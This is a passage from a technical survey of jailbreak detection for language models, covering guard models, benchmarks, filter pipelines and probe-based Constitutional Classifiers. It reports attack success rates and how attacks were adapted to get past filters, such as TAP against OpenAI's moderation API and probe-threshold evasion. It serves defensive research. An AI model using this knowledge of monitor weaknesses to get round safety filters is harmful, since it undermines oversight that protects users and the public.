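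Character changes are crude, since deleting "not" changes a sentence far more than deleting "a". In a May 2026 preprint, *Re-Triggering Safeguards within LLMs for Jailbreak Detection*, Lin, Niu and colleagues instead add noise to the token embeddings, the lists of numbers that enter the first layer. They search for noise that makes the target model refuse, and classify the prompt as a jailbreak if they find it within a set number of attempts.

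The method relies on a difference between jailbreak and harmless prompts. Exhaustive searches always found noise that made the model refuse a jailbreak prompt, but found none that made it refuse a harmless one. Changing the last token worked best. As the noise got stronger, the model alternated between refusing and answering as before, so no single strength works for every prompt.

To speed up the search, they looked at where successful noise had moved the embeddings. On Llama 2 and Vicuna, the noise moved a token towards one of three "anchor" tokens in about 90% of successful cases, so the detector tries those directions first and random strengths afterwards. They found the anchors using 30 jailbreak prompts per model, six from each of the five attack methods in the evaluation, so the search is partly adapted to the attacks it is tested on.

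On three open models of 7 to 13 billion parameters, the detector caught 87% to 100% of prompts from four attack methods, but only 52% to 68% of those from AutoDAN-Turbo, the strongest attack tested. It wrongly flagged at most 2% of ordinary instructions. In the same experiments, SmoothLLM and erase-and-check roughly halved Vicuna's accuracy at following instructions, while this detector left it unchanged. Adapting AutoDAN-Turbo to the defence raised the attack's success rate from 26% to 33% on Vicuna and from 10% to 17% on Llama 2.

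The harmless test prompts were general instructions, far from anything a model would refuse. A legitimate question about poisons or medication doses is closer to what a model would refuse, so noise might more easily cause a refusal.

Unlike the other methods here, this one needs access to the model's internals. A customer of a closed model can instead run the search on an open model, convert the altered embeddings back into words and send the resulting prompts to the API. This version detected 71% of PAIR attacks on GPT-4.1 and 83% on Gemini 2.5 when it used many prompts per input, but only 33% and 27% when it used one.

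### Counting the calls

The table shows how many model calls each method adds to the one needed to answer a harmless 100-token prompt. Erase-and-check makes its extra calls to the safety filter, which may be much smaller than the target model.

| Method | Setting | Extra calls |
|---|---|---|
| SmoothLLM | 10 copies, one of which supplies the answer | 9 |
| JailGuard | 8 altered versions | 8 |
| Erase-and-check, added text at the end | Up to 20 tokens | 21 |
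| Erase-and-check, one block anywhere | Up to 20 tokens | 1,811 |
| Erase-and-check, scattered tokens | Up to 3 tokens | 166,751 |
| Embedding noise | Search budget of 50 | 50 |

Harmless prompts take the most computation. Erase-and-check can stop at the first version that the filter flags, and the noise search can stop at the first refusal, but a harmless prompt usually triggers neither, so both methods run to the end. Since nearly all traffic is harmless, most prompts require this maximum computation.

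Using fewer versions of the prompt sometimes works nearly as well. JailGuard's accuracy did not drop much with four versions instead of eight. With just two copies and scattered replacements, SmoothLLM reduced GCG's success rate from 98.0% to 13.9% on Vicuna and from 52.0% to 3.1% on Llama 2. Both methods can also run their calls in parallel, which shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the number of calls.

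Robey and colleagues point out that GCG uses about 256,000 queries to make one suffix, while their defence typically uses 20 or fewer per prompt. This comparison makes the defence look more efficient than it is, because an attacker may be able to reuse a suffix, while the operator has to run the extra queries on every user prompt.

### Asking a model for a verdict

Asking a model whether something is harmful takes only one extra call. *LLM Self Defense* (Phute, Helbling and colleagues, 2023) has the target model answer the prompt, then has a second instance of the same model, or a different model, read the answer and state whether it is harmful. The checker never receives the jailbreak prompt, so a harmless request in a jailbreak wrapper causes no problem as long as the answer is harmless. The drawback is delay, because the system can't safely show the user anything until the check is complete.

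Phute and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and Llama 2-7B as judges of 50 harmful and 50 harmless answers from each model. When the prompt asked whether the text was harmful before showing it, Llama 2 flagged 42% of its own harmless answers, including one about opening a spreadsheet. When the text came first, it flagged 9%. Its detection rate was 96% with the question first and 98% with the text first. GPT-3.5 had no false alarms on its own answers in either order.

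SelfDefend checks the prompt instead, using a "shadow" model that runs alongside the target. *LLMs Can Defend Themselves Against Jailbreaking in a Practical Manner* (2024) introduced the idea and tested its feasibility by hand on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The full system, described in *SelfDefend* (2024), has two versions. The prompted version needs no training because it uses an existing model with instructions to look for harmful requests. The tuned version is a trained guardrail because the developers fine-tune the shadow model for the task, so its results are little evidence of what prompting alone can do. In both versions, the shadow model can start as soon as the prompt arrives, so the user may not have to wait much longer.

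### BELLS: prompted models against commercial products

The strongest early evidence for prompted judges comes from the BELLS benchmark. *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection* (Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn, 2025) compared general models with specialised products sold or published as guardrails. The title refers to a long-standing observation in AI research that general methods with more computing power tend to beat specialised ones.

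BELLS sorts prompts by how harmful they are and by whether they use a jailbreak. It has 990 plain prompts, split equally into harmless, borderline and harmful, with the harmful ones spread across eleven categories. It also has more than 5,000 jailbreak versions, made with narrative templates, text transformations such as encoding, or rewrites by PAIR. The general models received a short instruction to output 1 for a harmful prompt and 0 for a harmless one, with no definition of "harmful" and no examples.

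The overall score gives half its weight to avoiding false alarms:

$$\text{score} = \tfrac{1}{4}\,\text{TPR}_{\text{jailbreak}} + \tfrac{1}{4}\,\text{TPR}_{\text{plain}} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,(1 - \text{FPR})$$

A detector that flags everything or nothing scores 0.5. The table below includes all five specialised systems and the best and worst of the six general models. The paper's summary table appears to have the headings of its two detection columns reversed, judging by the paper's breakdown by harm category. The version below corrects this.

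| System | Jailbreak prompts detected | Plain harmful prompts detected | FPR | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, prompted | 86.8% | 86.6% | 1.5% | 0.926 |
| Mistral Large, prompted | 64.4% | 87.0% | 10.6% | 0.825 |
| NeMo | 79.5% | 86.2% | 18.9% | 0.820 |
| Lakera Guard | 77.8% | 66.5% | 10.1% | 0.810 |
| LLM Guard | 79.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.700 |
| LangKit | 54.9% | 23.6% | 6.3% | 0.665 |
| Prompt Guard | 54.5% | 4.9% | 0.6% | 0.646 |

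GPT-4 clearly leads, but Mistral Large and NeMo are effectively tied, since the margins of error are several times larger than the gap between them. NeMo, the best "specialised" system, is itself a general model, GPT-3.5, prompted with a more elaborate instruction, so its result also supports the case for prompting.

LLM Guard and Prompt Guard do worst on plain harmful questions, which they were not designed to detect. Mariaccia and colleagues defend the test by arguing that a real misuse filter has to handle both these and jailbreaks. That is reasonable for someone choosing a single filter, but the first column matters more for jailbreak detection alone, and LLM Guard beats Mistral Large by 15 points in that column. The false-positive rate covers only plain harmless prompts, so the score doesn't penalise a system for flagging harmless requests in jailbreak wrappers. GPT-4 also helped label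 the data, which may have given it a small advantage.

Asking a general model to judge prompts also has practical problems. The Llama models in the study failed to give a usable verdict more than half the time, so the researchers left them out. In the "expert advice" category, none of the general models caught more than 30% of the harmful prompts, while Lakera Guard caught 43.3%. With only a one-line instruction, each model applies its own standard of harm, which may differ from the operator's.

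*BELLS-O*, the 2026 successor to BELLS, tested newer systems and concluded that its results "refine rather than confirm" the bitter lesson. On harmless requests in jailbreak wrappers, the median false-positive rate was 14.2% for prompted general models and 50.4% for dedicated detectors. The general models were 37 times slower at the median. Newer or larger general models mostly raised fewer false alarms without catching more attacks. On prompt injection, two dedicated detectors did better than every general model.

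### Does the judge share the target's blind spots?

If the judge and the target are the same model, a prompt that jailbreaks the target might also get past the judge, because both have the same gaps in safety training. Any judge that reads the prompt may also follow the attacker's instructions in it.

The usual reply is that judging and answering are different tasks. A role-play prompt works by making compliance the most natural continuation of the text. When the same prompt appears inside a question about whether it is harmful, the natural continuation is a verdict. BELLS supports this reply by comparing how models classify a prompt with how they respond to it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was inconsistent on about 30% of prompts, and Mistral Large on more than 50%. In many of these cases, the model answered a question it had separately classified as harmful. The percentages also include prompts that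 a model called harmless but refused, so they overstate how often a judge would have stopped a harmful answer. In related work, *The Self-Execution Benchmark* (2025) found that models struggle to predict whether they would refuse a request.

However, inconsistency doesn't show that the two kinds of failure are independent. The risk depends on how often the judge misses the attacks that the target model answers. Suppose the target answers 20% of attacks and the judge misses 10%. If the failures are independent, 2% of attacks get past both. If the target answers every attack that the judge misses, 10% get past both, and the judge only halves the risk.

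Phute and colleagues' experiment gives a rough estimate for judges that read answers. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 each caught 98% of their own harmful answers and 100% of the other model's. The objection predicts this gap, but with 50 harmful answers per model, the gap is only one answer. The researchers had also selected Llama 2's answers for being explicitly harmful, which made them easier to catch.

Using several different models should reduce the overlap. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection*, a blog post about BELLS, reports that a majority vote among GPT-4o, Grok 2 and Gemini 2.5 raised the best detection rate from 90% to 94% on a set of 100 harmful and harmless prompts. This is a gain of only a few prompts, and it requires three calls instead of one.

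## Guard models fine-tuned on labelled prompts

To build a guard model, developers write down a standard of harm, collect prompts and responses labelled according to it, and fine-tune a language model to output the label. The guard runs alongside the target model and reads only text. A prompted judge instead applies whatever standard of harm it learned in general training.

### Llama Guard

*Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023), from Meta, set out the method that most later guards follow. It starts with six categories of harm: violence and hate, sexual content, illegal weapons, controlled substances, self-harm, and criminal planning. Written guidelines define what is allowed in each category. For example, they permit discussion of violence but not text that encourages it or helps someone plan it.

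The researchers built their training data from the opening user messages in a dataset that Anthropic had collected for harmlessness research. An internal Llama model wrote the answers, some cooperative and some refusing. Meta's in-house red team then labelled each prompt and each answer as safe or unsafe and assigned a category. The researchers used three quarters of the resulting 13,997 labelled prompt-response pairs for training. Criminal planning accounted for 3,915 of the prompts and self-harm for only 89.

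The base model was Llama 2-7B. Each training example contains the guidelines $g$, a conversation $x$ and an instruction to judge either the user's messages or the assistant's. The correct output $y$ begins with "safe" or "unsafe", and unsafe cases continue with the codes of the violated categories. Fine-tuning adjusts the weights to reduce

$$-\log p(y \mid g, x)$$

which is the ordinary language-model objective applied to labels. It took 500 steps, about one pass through the data.

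Because the verdict is always the first token, its probability serves as the detector's score:

$$s(x) = p(\text{"unsafe"} \mid g, x)$$

The operator calibrates a threshold $\tau$ on this score, as with any other detector. If the guard gives "unsafe" a probability of 0.3 and $\tau$ is 0.2, the system flags the prompt even though "safe" is the more likely word.

Since the guidelines are part of the input, an operator can change the policy by editing text. This works only if the guard follows the guidelines it receives instead of the ones it learned in training. Inan and colleagues therefore deleted random categories from some training inputs. From other inputs, they deleted every category the example violated and changed the label to "safe". They also shuffled the category numbers so the model could not memorise them.

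The Llama Guard paper measures results by the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), roughly the average precision as lowering the threshold raises the TPR from 0 to 1. Random guessing scores the share of harmful examples, which is about 0.48 for the prompts in Llama Guard's own test set. On those prompts, Llama Guard scored 0.945 and OpenAI's moderation API scored 0.764, but the test used Llama Guard's policy. On OpenAI's moderation dataset, which follows OpenAI's policy, the API scored 0.856. Llama Guard came close with its original guidelines, at 0.837, and scored 0.847 with OpenAI's categories in their place and 0.872 with two to four examples per category added.

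### Adversarial data, small encoders and reasoning

Llama Guard did much worse when the harmful request came in a jailbreak wrapper. Rao, Han and colleagues (2024), in *WildGuard*, measured this with the F1 score, which weights precision and TPR equally:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{TPR}}{\text{precision} + \text{TPR}}$$

On a scale of 0 to 100, Llama Guard scored 70.5 on plain prompts and 32.6 on adversarial ones. Llama Guard 2 scored 85.6 and 46.1.

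Their own guard, WildGuard, is Mistral-7B fine-tuned on 86,759 items. Many of these are requests that a language model rewrote using two to seven jailbreak tactics found in real conversations. The researchers rewrote harmless requests in the same way, so that the guard would not learn to treat every request that used these tactics as an attack. WildGuard scored 91.7 on plain prompts and 85.5 on adversarial ones. Without the synthetic adversarial data, the second score fell to 77.1, which is still far above Llama Guard's, so that data explains only part of the improvement over Llama Guard. Some of the rest probably comes from WildGuard's broader data and from a test that uses its own definition of harm.

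WildGuard also labels whether the target model refused, which can reveal that the model is overcautious. If a user asks how to kill a Python process, a correct answer and a needless refusal are both harmless, so a harm label doesn't distinguish them.

WildGuard cut the success rate of 2,000 jailbreak prompts against Tulu-2-7B, an open chat model, from 79.8% to 2.4% when it filtered both prompts and answers. With Llama Guard 2 as the filter, the rate was 53.1%. WildGuard caused a refusal for one of 250 harmless prompts in jailbreak wrappers. However, the test attacks came from WildJailbreak, a dataset made with the same rewriting method as WildGuard's training attacks, so the 2.4% applies to a kind of attack WildGuard was trained on.

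Meta's Prompt Guard, released in 2024, is much smaller. It is an encoder, a model that reads a whole text and outputs probabilities for a fixed set of labels instead of generating words. According to its model card, *Prompt Guard 86M*, it has 86 million parameters plus 192 million for its vocabulary, and can run without a GPU. It reads up to 512 tokens at a time, so an operator has to split longer prompts. Its labels are "benign", "injection" and "jailbreak", with no list of harmful topics, which explains its poor result on plain harmful prompts in BELLS.

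On test data from the same sources as its training data, Prompt Guard detected 99.9% of jailbreaks with a false-positive rate of 0.4%. On an unfamiliar dataset, detection fell only slightly, to 97.5%, but the false-positive rate rose about tenfold, to 3.9%.

The 2025 version addresses this problem with a training objective that discourages overfitting to the harmless examples. Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M* reports AUROCs of 0.987 for the old version and 0.998 for the new one on a private test with unfamiliar attacks and harmless prompts. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the old version caught 21.2% of attacks and the new one 97.5%. A 22-million-parameter version caught 88.7% and took 19 milliseconds per check, compared with 92 for the 86-million-parameter version. Meta now tells developers to migrate to the new models. These are designed to flag any explicit attempt to override earlier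 instructions, even when the request is harmless, such as one for a bread recipe in a jailbreak template.

*GuardReasoner* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) instead uses more computation for each verdict by having the guard write out its reasoning first. To create training data, they gave GPT-4o labelled examples and had it write the reasoning that leads to each label, which produced 127,544 examples with about 460,000 reasoning steps. They fine-tuned Llama models of 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters on this data. They then took cases that the guard got right on some attempts and wrong on others, and trained it to prefer the correct attempts, giving more weight to cases with more errors.

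The 8-billion-parameter version of GuardReasoner had a weighted average F1 of 81.1 on six sets of prompts, compared with 78.0 for WildGuard and 68.5 for Llama Guard 3. Nearly all of its lead over WildGuard comes from ToxicChat, which makes up 41% of the average. GuardReasoner's training data included examples from ToxicChat, so the lead may come as much from familiar data as from reasoning. On WildGuard's own test, which contains jailbreak prompts, GuardReasoner scored 89.2 and WildGuard 88.9. Newer results cast doubt on the need for reasoning. In *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026), a 2-billion-parameter guard that outputs only a label averaged 77.3 on responses, while a 3-billion-parameter reasoning guard averaged 76.6.

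### Open guard models in 2026

By 2026, the usual baselines were larger. *GLiGuard* (2026) compares its new guard with Llama Guard 4 (12 billion parameters), Qwen3Guard (8 billion), PolyGuard-Qwen (7 billion) and ShieldGemma (27 billion), among others. But the highest reported scores on prompts come from much smaller models by the company Astroware AI. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) reports an average F1 over seven benchmarks of 90.9 for a guard with 0.8 billion parameters and 92.0 for a version with 4 billion. PolyGuard-Qwen, the best of the other open guards in the comparison, scores 87.0.

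HaloGuard's developers attribute the result mainly to the data. Following Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, they wrote a policy document and used language models to generate examples from it. The document has 46 policies divided into 2,940 subcategories. For each harmful subcategory, they generated harmless counterparts with the same topic and vocabulary but a different intent, so that the guard could not rely on keywords. The dataset has about 1.26 million records in 46 languages.

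| Guard | Year | Parameters | Labelled examples | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 2023 | 7 billion | 13,997 | Written policy in the input |
| WildGuard | 2024 | 7 billion | 86,759 | Adversarial data and refusal labels |
| Prompt Guard | 2024 | 86 million, plus vocabulary | Not stated on the model card | Small encoder for attack patterns |
| GuardReasoner | 2025 | 1, 3 or 8 billion | 127,544 | Reasoning before the verdict |
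| HaloGuard 1.0 | 2026 | 0.8 or 4 billion | 1,259,451 | Synthetic harmful and harmless pairs |

The average of 90.9 comes from the developers' own comparison and is not a jailbreak detection rate. Liu and colleagues used six of the seven benchmarks and list only two of them, ToxicChat and WildGuard's test, as containing adversarial prompts. The smaller HaloGuard has a false-positive rate of 4.3% and misses 9.5% of harmful prompts. At those rates, if one prompt in a thousand were harmful, about one alarm in 48 would be correct. The developers argue, plausibly, that most of the apparent misses are labelling errors in the benchmarks, but they were judging their own model's mistakes.

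Checking responses remains harder than checking prompts. *HaloGuard 2.0* (November 2026) adds a guard that scores a response while the target model is still producing it. Its average F1 on responses is 83.3. On the three benchmarks that label both prompts and responses, guards of the same size did worse on the responses.

### How a detector trained once gets worse

Benchmark scores describe a guard at one moment, but attackers keep inventing new prompts. *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect with 3,900 jailbreak prompts and 19,650 harmless ones dated between February and December 2023.

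The harmless prompts are real messages from WildChat, a collection of logged chatbot conversations. Piet and colleagues reconstructed most of the jailbreak prompts from 188 archived snapshots of JailbreakChat, a website where users shared jailbreak templates and voted on them. They drew ten templates per day for 300 days, favouring those with the most votes or the fastest-rising vote counts, and inserted a different harmful request into each. They took the other 900 jailbreak prompts from forums and prompt-sharing sites, after discarding many entries that an earlier dataset had mislabelled.

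Llama-3.2-3B was fine-tuned on the first month of labelled data and left unchanged for the next nine months. The share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%.

The researchers then retrained the detector every week. In one version, people labelled all the new prompts. In the other, the previous week's detector labelled them and the researchers treated its labels as correct, a method known as self-training. The table shows the share of jailbreaks missed over the whole period.

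| Training | Missed at 1% FPR | Missed at 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|
| First month only | 2.0% | 4.2% |
| Weekly retraining on human labels | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Weekly retraining on its own labels | 0.2% | 0.3% |

Self-training worked because the attacks changed slowly. Each week's detector still classified nearly all of the next week's prompts correctly, so its labels were almost identical to human ones. It would probably work less well in practice, because the 3,000 prompts from JailbreakChat use only 76 templates, an average of 39 prompts each, so the detector has already seen the templates of most new prompts. The researchers also assumed that attackers did not know about the detector. An attacker who did could try to corrupt its labels.

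Self-training also needed enough human-labelled data at the start. With one week of it instead of a month, the self-trained detector could not reach a false-positive rate of 0.1%. At 0.3%, it missed 2.7% of jailbreaks when retrained weekly. When retrained every two months, it missed 4.5%, no better than a detector that was never retrained. Retraining only on the most uncertain half of the data, to save computation, also removed the benefit of self-training. With the language model frozen and only a small classifier trained on top, self-training made detection slightly worse, although retraining on human labels still worked very well.

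The detector still did poorly on new attack families. Piet and colleagues tested it on GCG and AutoDAN, two automated attacks absent from their data. It caught 14% of the GCG prompts and 10% of the AutoDAN prompts that produced harmful answers.

A second detector, called active monitoring, did much better on the same prompts, catching 79% and 51% without fitting any weights. If a moderation filter finds the target's answer harmful, a language model separates the possible jailbreak template from the request inside it. The system inserts ten other harmful requests into the template and runs each through a model. If the answers cover at least five types of harm, it flags the template as a jailbreak. On the main dataset, it caught 95.9% of the jailbreaks that produced harmful answers, with a false-positive rate of 1%. The retrained detector did better on that dataset, and active monitoring cannot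 act before the target has answered. It is more useful for finding new kinds of attack that analysts can add to the training data.

### Filters before and after the target model

Most jailbreak research reports success against a model with no filters, but deployed systems often check both the prompt and the answer. Xin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, tested the full pipeline of input filter, target model and output filter. They used 417 harmful requests, ten attack methods, five open models of 7 or 8 billion parameters and two versions of GPT-4. The six filters were Llama Guard, Prompt Guard, OpenAI's moderation API, GradSafe, InjecGuard (a classifier for prompt injections) and OpenAI's reasoning model o3, prompted as a judge.

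The pass rate is the share of harmful requests that a filter detects neither in the prompt nor in the answer. These are the results for six attacks on Mistral-7B:

| Attack | Method | ASR without a filter | Pass rate, OpenAI API | Pass rate, Llama Guard | Pass rate, o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoDAN | Genetic search | 98% | 37% | 13% | 5% |
| TAP | Machine rewriting | 98% | 28% | 8% | 1% |
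| PAIR | Machine rewriting | 94% | 18% | 9% | 0% |
| ReNeLLM | Rewriting inside a scenario | 85% | 25% | 7% | 2% |
| DrAttack | Splitting the request | 67% | 29% | 26% | 2% |
| CodeChameleon | Encoding as a coding task | 42% | 64% | 20% | 0% |

CodeChameleon prompts get past the OpenAI filter more often than they jailbreak the target model when there is no filter, because the model may refuse or misunderstand prompts that the filter lets through.

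Xin and colleagues conclude that at least one filter can detect nearly every technique they tested. Prompt Guard's results overstate how easy this is, because it flagged almost every attack but also flagged every harmless prompt in a separate test without jailbreaks. The conclusion still holds without Prompt Guard, since o3 let through at most 9% of requests for any combination of attack and target model. However, an operator has to choose filters in advance, and running all six would combine their false alarms.

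In the test without jailbreaks, Llama Guard caught 96% of harmful prompts and flagged 6% of harmless ones. o3 caught 99% and flagged 14%, while OpenAI's API caught 77% and flagged 5%. The harmless prompts were deliberately difficult, each sharing a topic with a harmful request, so ordinary traffic would probably cause fewer false alarms. One prompt wrongly flagged was a request for a poem about the Holocaust. Llama Guard took 0.028 seconds per case for both checks, while o3 took 7.2 seconds and cost about one cent.

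Those attacks were not designed to get past a filter. In a smaller experiment, Xin and colleagues adapted TAP to OpenAI's moderation API. TAP's success rate against Mistral-7B with the filter in place rose from 28.4% to 88.3%, close to the 97.6% it achieved with no filter. The researchers emphasise that the adapted attack needed more iterations, but the average rose only from 2.0 to 3.4, a small increase for an automated attack. They did not repeat the experiment with Llama Guard or o3, so it's unclear how much better the stronger filters would perform against adapted attacks.

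### What training buys and what it costs

The main advantage of a guard like Llama Guard is its explicit policy, which an operator can read, argue about and change. A perplexity threshold has no such policy. Because a guard needs only text, it also works with any target model, including a closed one behind an API. The operator can update the guard without changing the target. Piet and colleagues note that retraining a frontier model is slow and expensive, so its safety training may be months behind the latest jailbreaks, while a separate detector can be updated every week.

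These advantages depend on labelled data, which is expensive to collect and often ambiguous. Three people labelled each item in WildGuard's test set, and they agreed only moderately on whether prompts were harmful, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.55 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Synthetic data is cheaper, but it reflects the judgement of the model that generated it. Small policy changes may need only new guidelines, but larger ones need more training. This takes less data if the model has already been trained as a guard. On ToxicChat, Llama Guard needed 20% of the training data to match Llama 2-7B fine-tuned on all of it.

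Running another model also takes time and computing power. A 7-billion-parameter guard in front of a target of the same size roughly doubles the computation needed to process a prompt, though the guard outputs only one token. A 0.8-billion-parameter guard adds closer to a tenth. If the small guards are as good as their developers report, saving computation is a weaker reason to use the target's own signals than it was in 2023.

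Attackers can also target the guard itself. Inan and colleagues warn that prompt injection could alter Llama Guard's classifications, and Meta warns that attackers can use Prompt Guard's public weights to design prompts that it misclassifies.

A more basic limitation is that a prompt guard gives the same score whichever target model it protects. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) examined 41,944 prompt-response pairs from seven open models of 2 to 27 billion parameters. At least 93% of the responses to prompts labelled malicious were safe. Only 8.5% of the prompts drew a harmful response from any of the models, and only 3.5% of those drew one from all seven. Guards fine-tuned to predict harmful outcomes had an AUPRC of up to 0.885 when given the response, but between 0.05 and 0.51 when given only the prompt. Blocking a request the target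 would have refused anyway does little harm, so the 93% overstates the problem for users. But the low scores from prompts alone suggest that a prompt's text contains limited information about whether a particular model will comply.

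## Trained probes and Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

A detector that uses the target model's own signals may still need training. The main example is the linear probe, a small classifier trained on a model's hidden states. In 2025 Anthropic published a jailbreak defence built entirely from separate guard models. By January 2026 it had a system in which a probe screens all traffic and a guard model checks only the suspicious part.

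### A constitution and two guard models

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) generated training data from a constitution, a list of permitted and restricted content written in ordinary language. The version for chemical weapons permits explaining high-school chemistry and restricts purifying controlled chemicals. A language model without safety training wrote requests and answers for each category. The researchers then translated and paraphrased these examples, put them into jailbreak templates and had a model invent further attacks. A developer can cover a new danger by editing the constitution and generating new data.

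The researchers fine-tuned two Claude models on the results. One is an input classifier that reads the prompt, and the other is an output classifier that scores the answer after every token, so the system can stop it partway through.

In the main test, about 183 active participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that works on most questions in a domain. They tried to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. No jailbreak they reported drew answers to all ten with at least half the detail of an unrestricted model's answers. However, this prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, so nobody could have deployed it.

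The better-known figures for refusals and compute come from a later version, which used smaller classifiers and covered only chemical weapons. It cut the success rate of automated jailbreaks from 86% to under 5%. Refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points on a sample of 5,000 real conversations, and compute use rose by 23.7%. This version was usable, but the paper tested it with automated jailbreaks, and its thorough human test was of the earlier, unusable version. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* later reported that a bug bounty on the first generation had found one universal jailbreak.

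### Reusing the target model's computation

A linear probe replaces the second language model with a weighted sum. For each token $t$, it computes

$$z_t = w^\top h_t + b, \qquad p_t = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z_t}}$$

where $h_t$ is the hidden state, $w$ holds one weight for each number in it, and $b$ is a constant. The sum $z_t$ is called a logit, and $p_t$ is the predicted probability that the text is harmful. A logit of 0 means 50%, and a logit of 3 means 95%. Training adjusts $w$ and $b$ on labelled examples and leaves the target model unchanged.

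Anthropic first compared probes with guard models in 2025, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues. They trained on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of which sought information about biological weapons. Tehabsim and colleagues fitted their linear probe on 1,600. The detectors in this study read only the prompt.

A probe gives one score per token, so the researchers had to turn many scores into one. They tried three ways:

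- The mean probe averages the hidden states over the whole prompt. It did worse than the smallest guard model in the study, which had 0.6% of the target's computing cost, because a harmful passage can be a tiny part of a long prompt.
- The moving-average probe keeps a running score, half of which comes from the newest token, and reports the highest value it reaches.
- The suffix probe adds a question about whether the prompt is harmful and reads the hidden state at the end of it.

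The second and third probes performed better than a guard model that uses 2% of the target's compute and worse than one that uses 9%, so Anthropic slightly understates the result when it says that probes are comparable to a classifier 2% of the target's size. The moving-average probe adds almost no computation, while the suffix probe adds about 3% because the target has to process the extra question.

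Retraining only the target's last layer as a classifier worked better still. It performed about as well as a guard model that uses 25% as much compute as the target, while using an estimated 4% in an illustrative setup. Retraining more layers brought no clear improvement, which suggests that the hidden states contain most of the useful information before anyone trains a detector.

The study's test set included 2,500 prompts from the red-teaming of the first Constitutional Classifiers. The red-teamers were attacking other models and knew nothing about the probes, so the test is weak evidence of how the probes would perform against adaptive attackers. Cunningham and colleagues point out that probes could do worse under direct attack, partly because they depend on the same model that the attacker is trying to manipulate.

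### Training a probe for streaming

A chatbot shows its answer as it writes, so a detector has to score unfinished text, but the training labels apply to whole exchanges. Suppose two exchanges begin with the same harmless paragraph and only one goes on to give dangerous instructions. An ordinary training objective treats the paragraph as harmful in one exchange and harmless in the other, which pushes the probe's prediction for that paragraph towards 50%.

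Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, made two changes to deal with this problem. The first is to average the logits over the latest 16 tokens:

$$\bar z_t = \frac{1}{16}\sum_{k=0}^{15} z_{t-k}$$

If one odd token has a logit of 20 and the fifteen before it have logits of −4, the average of all 16 is −2.5, still on the harmless side. A harmful passage raises the logits of many tokens in a row, so it still raises the average. In deployment the researchers use an exponential moving average instead, because it requires storing only one number between tokens.

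The second change is a softmax-weighted loss. For an exchange with label $y$ (1 for harmful, 0 for harmless), the probe's training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_t a_t\,\ell\big(y, \sigma(\bar z_t)\big), \qquad a_t = \frac{e^{\bar z_t}}{\sum_{t'} e^{\bar z_{t'}}}$$

where $\sigma$ converts a logit into a probability, as above, and $\ell$ is the usual penalty for a wrong probability. The weight $a_t$ is largest where the probe's score is highest. In a harmful exchange, a token with an averaged logit of −4 gets about 1/1,100 of the weight of a token at 3. The probe can therefore score the harmless opening as harmless at almost no penalty. In a harmless exchange, the same rule puts most of the weight on the token closest to causing a false alarm. That suits streaming, where a single alarm ends the answer.

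Removing either of the two changes roughly tripled the attack success rate, according to the research digest *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026*. Performance also fell when the researchers used much shorter or longer averaging windows, or hidden states from fewer layers. The best probe used every layer and let through about 1.4% of attacks.

In a model with 46 layers and 4,096 numbers per hidden state, a probe on all layers needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token ($2 \times 46 \times 4{,}096$). A separate guard model with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations per token, roughly 21,000 times as many.

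The researchers set the probe and two guards to each refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat. On about 7,000 exchanges from human red-teaming, the probe nearly matched the guard fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5 and beat the other guard, which was a third of that size. But despite the equal refusal rates on general traffic, the probe flagged more harmless science questions than the guards did, a difference that chemists and biologists would notice.

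### The January 2026 system

The first generation used two classifiers, one for the prompt and one for the answer, so it could miss attacks in which each looked harmless separately. Cunningham and colleagues fixed this without a probe by replacing both with an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the prompt. This change more than halved the rate at which red-teamers found serious vulnerabilities, but the safeguards needed 50% more compute.

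To reduce that cost, the final system works in stages:

1. A linear probe scores every exchange as Claude Sonnet 4.5 processes it.
2. If the score passes a low threshold, the exchange goes to a guard fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5.
3. The system combines the two logits and refuses if the result is too high:

$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{guard}}$$

Combining scores helps most when the classifiers make different mistakes. Suppose that on jailbreaks, each of two classifiers' logits follow a bell curve whose mean is two standard deviations above the threshold. Each classifier alone misses 2.3% of attacks. If their errors have correlation $\rho$, averaging the logits multiplies the standard deviation by $\sqrt{(1+\rho)/2}$. The average misses 2.0% of attacks at a correlation of 0.9, 1.0% at 0.5 and 0.2% at zero.

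The measurements fit this explanation. On jailbreak attempts, the probe's ranking of exchanges matched the Haiku guard's less closely than the second guard's ranking did. Adding the probe to the Haiku guard also reduced successful attacks much more than adding the second guard did. The researchers chose the weights for this comparison using the test data, which makes every combination look better than it would on new data, but equal weights did nearly as well.

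The combination helps only with exchanges that reach the second stage. If an attack keeps the probe's score below the first threshold, the guard never checks it. The system limits this risk by setting that threshold low, which is practical because a false alarm at the first stage uses only a little extra computation and is invisible to the user.

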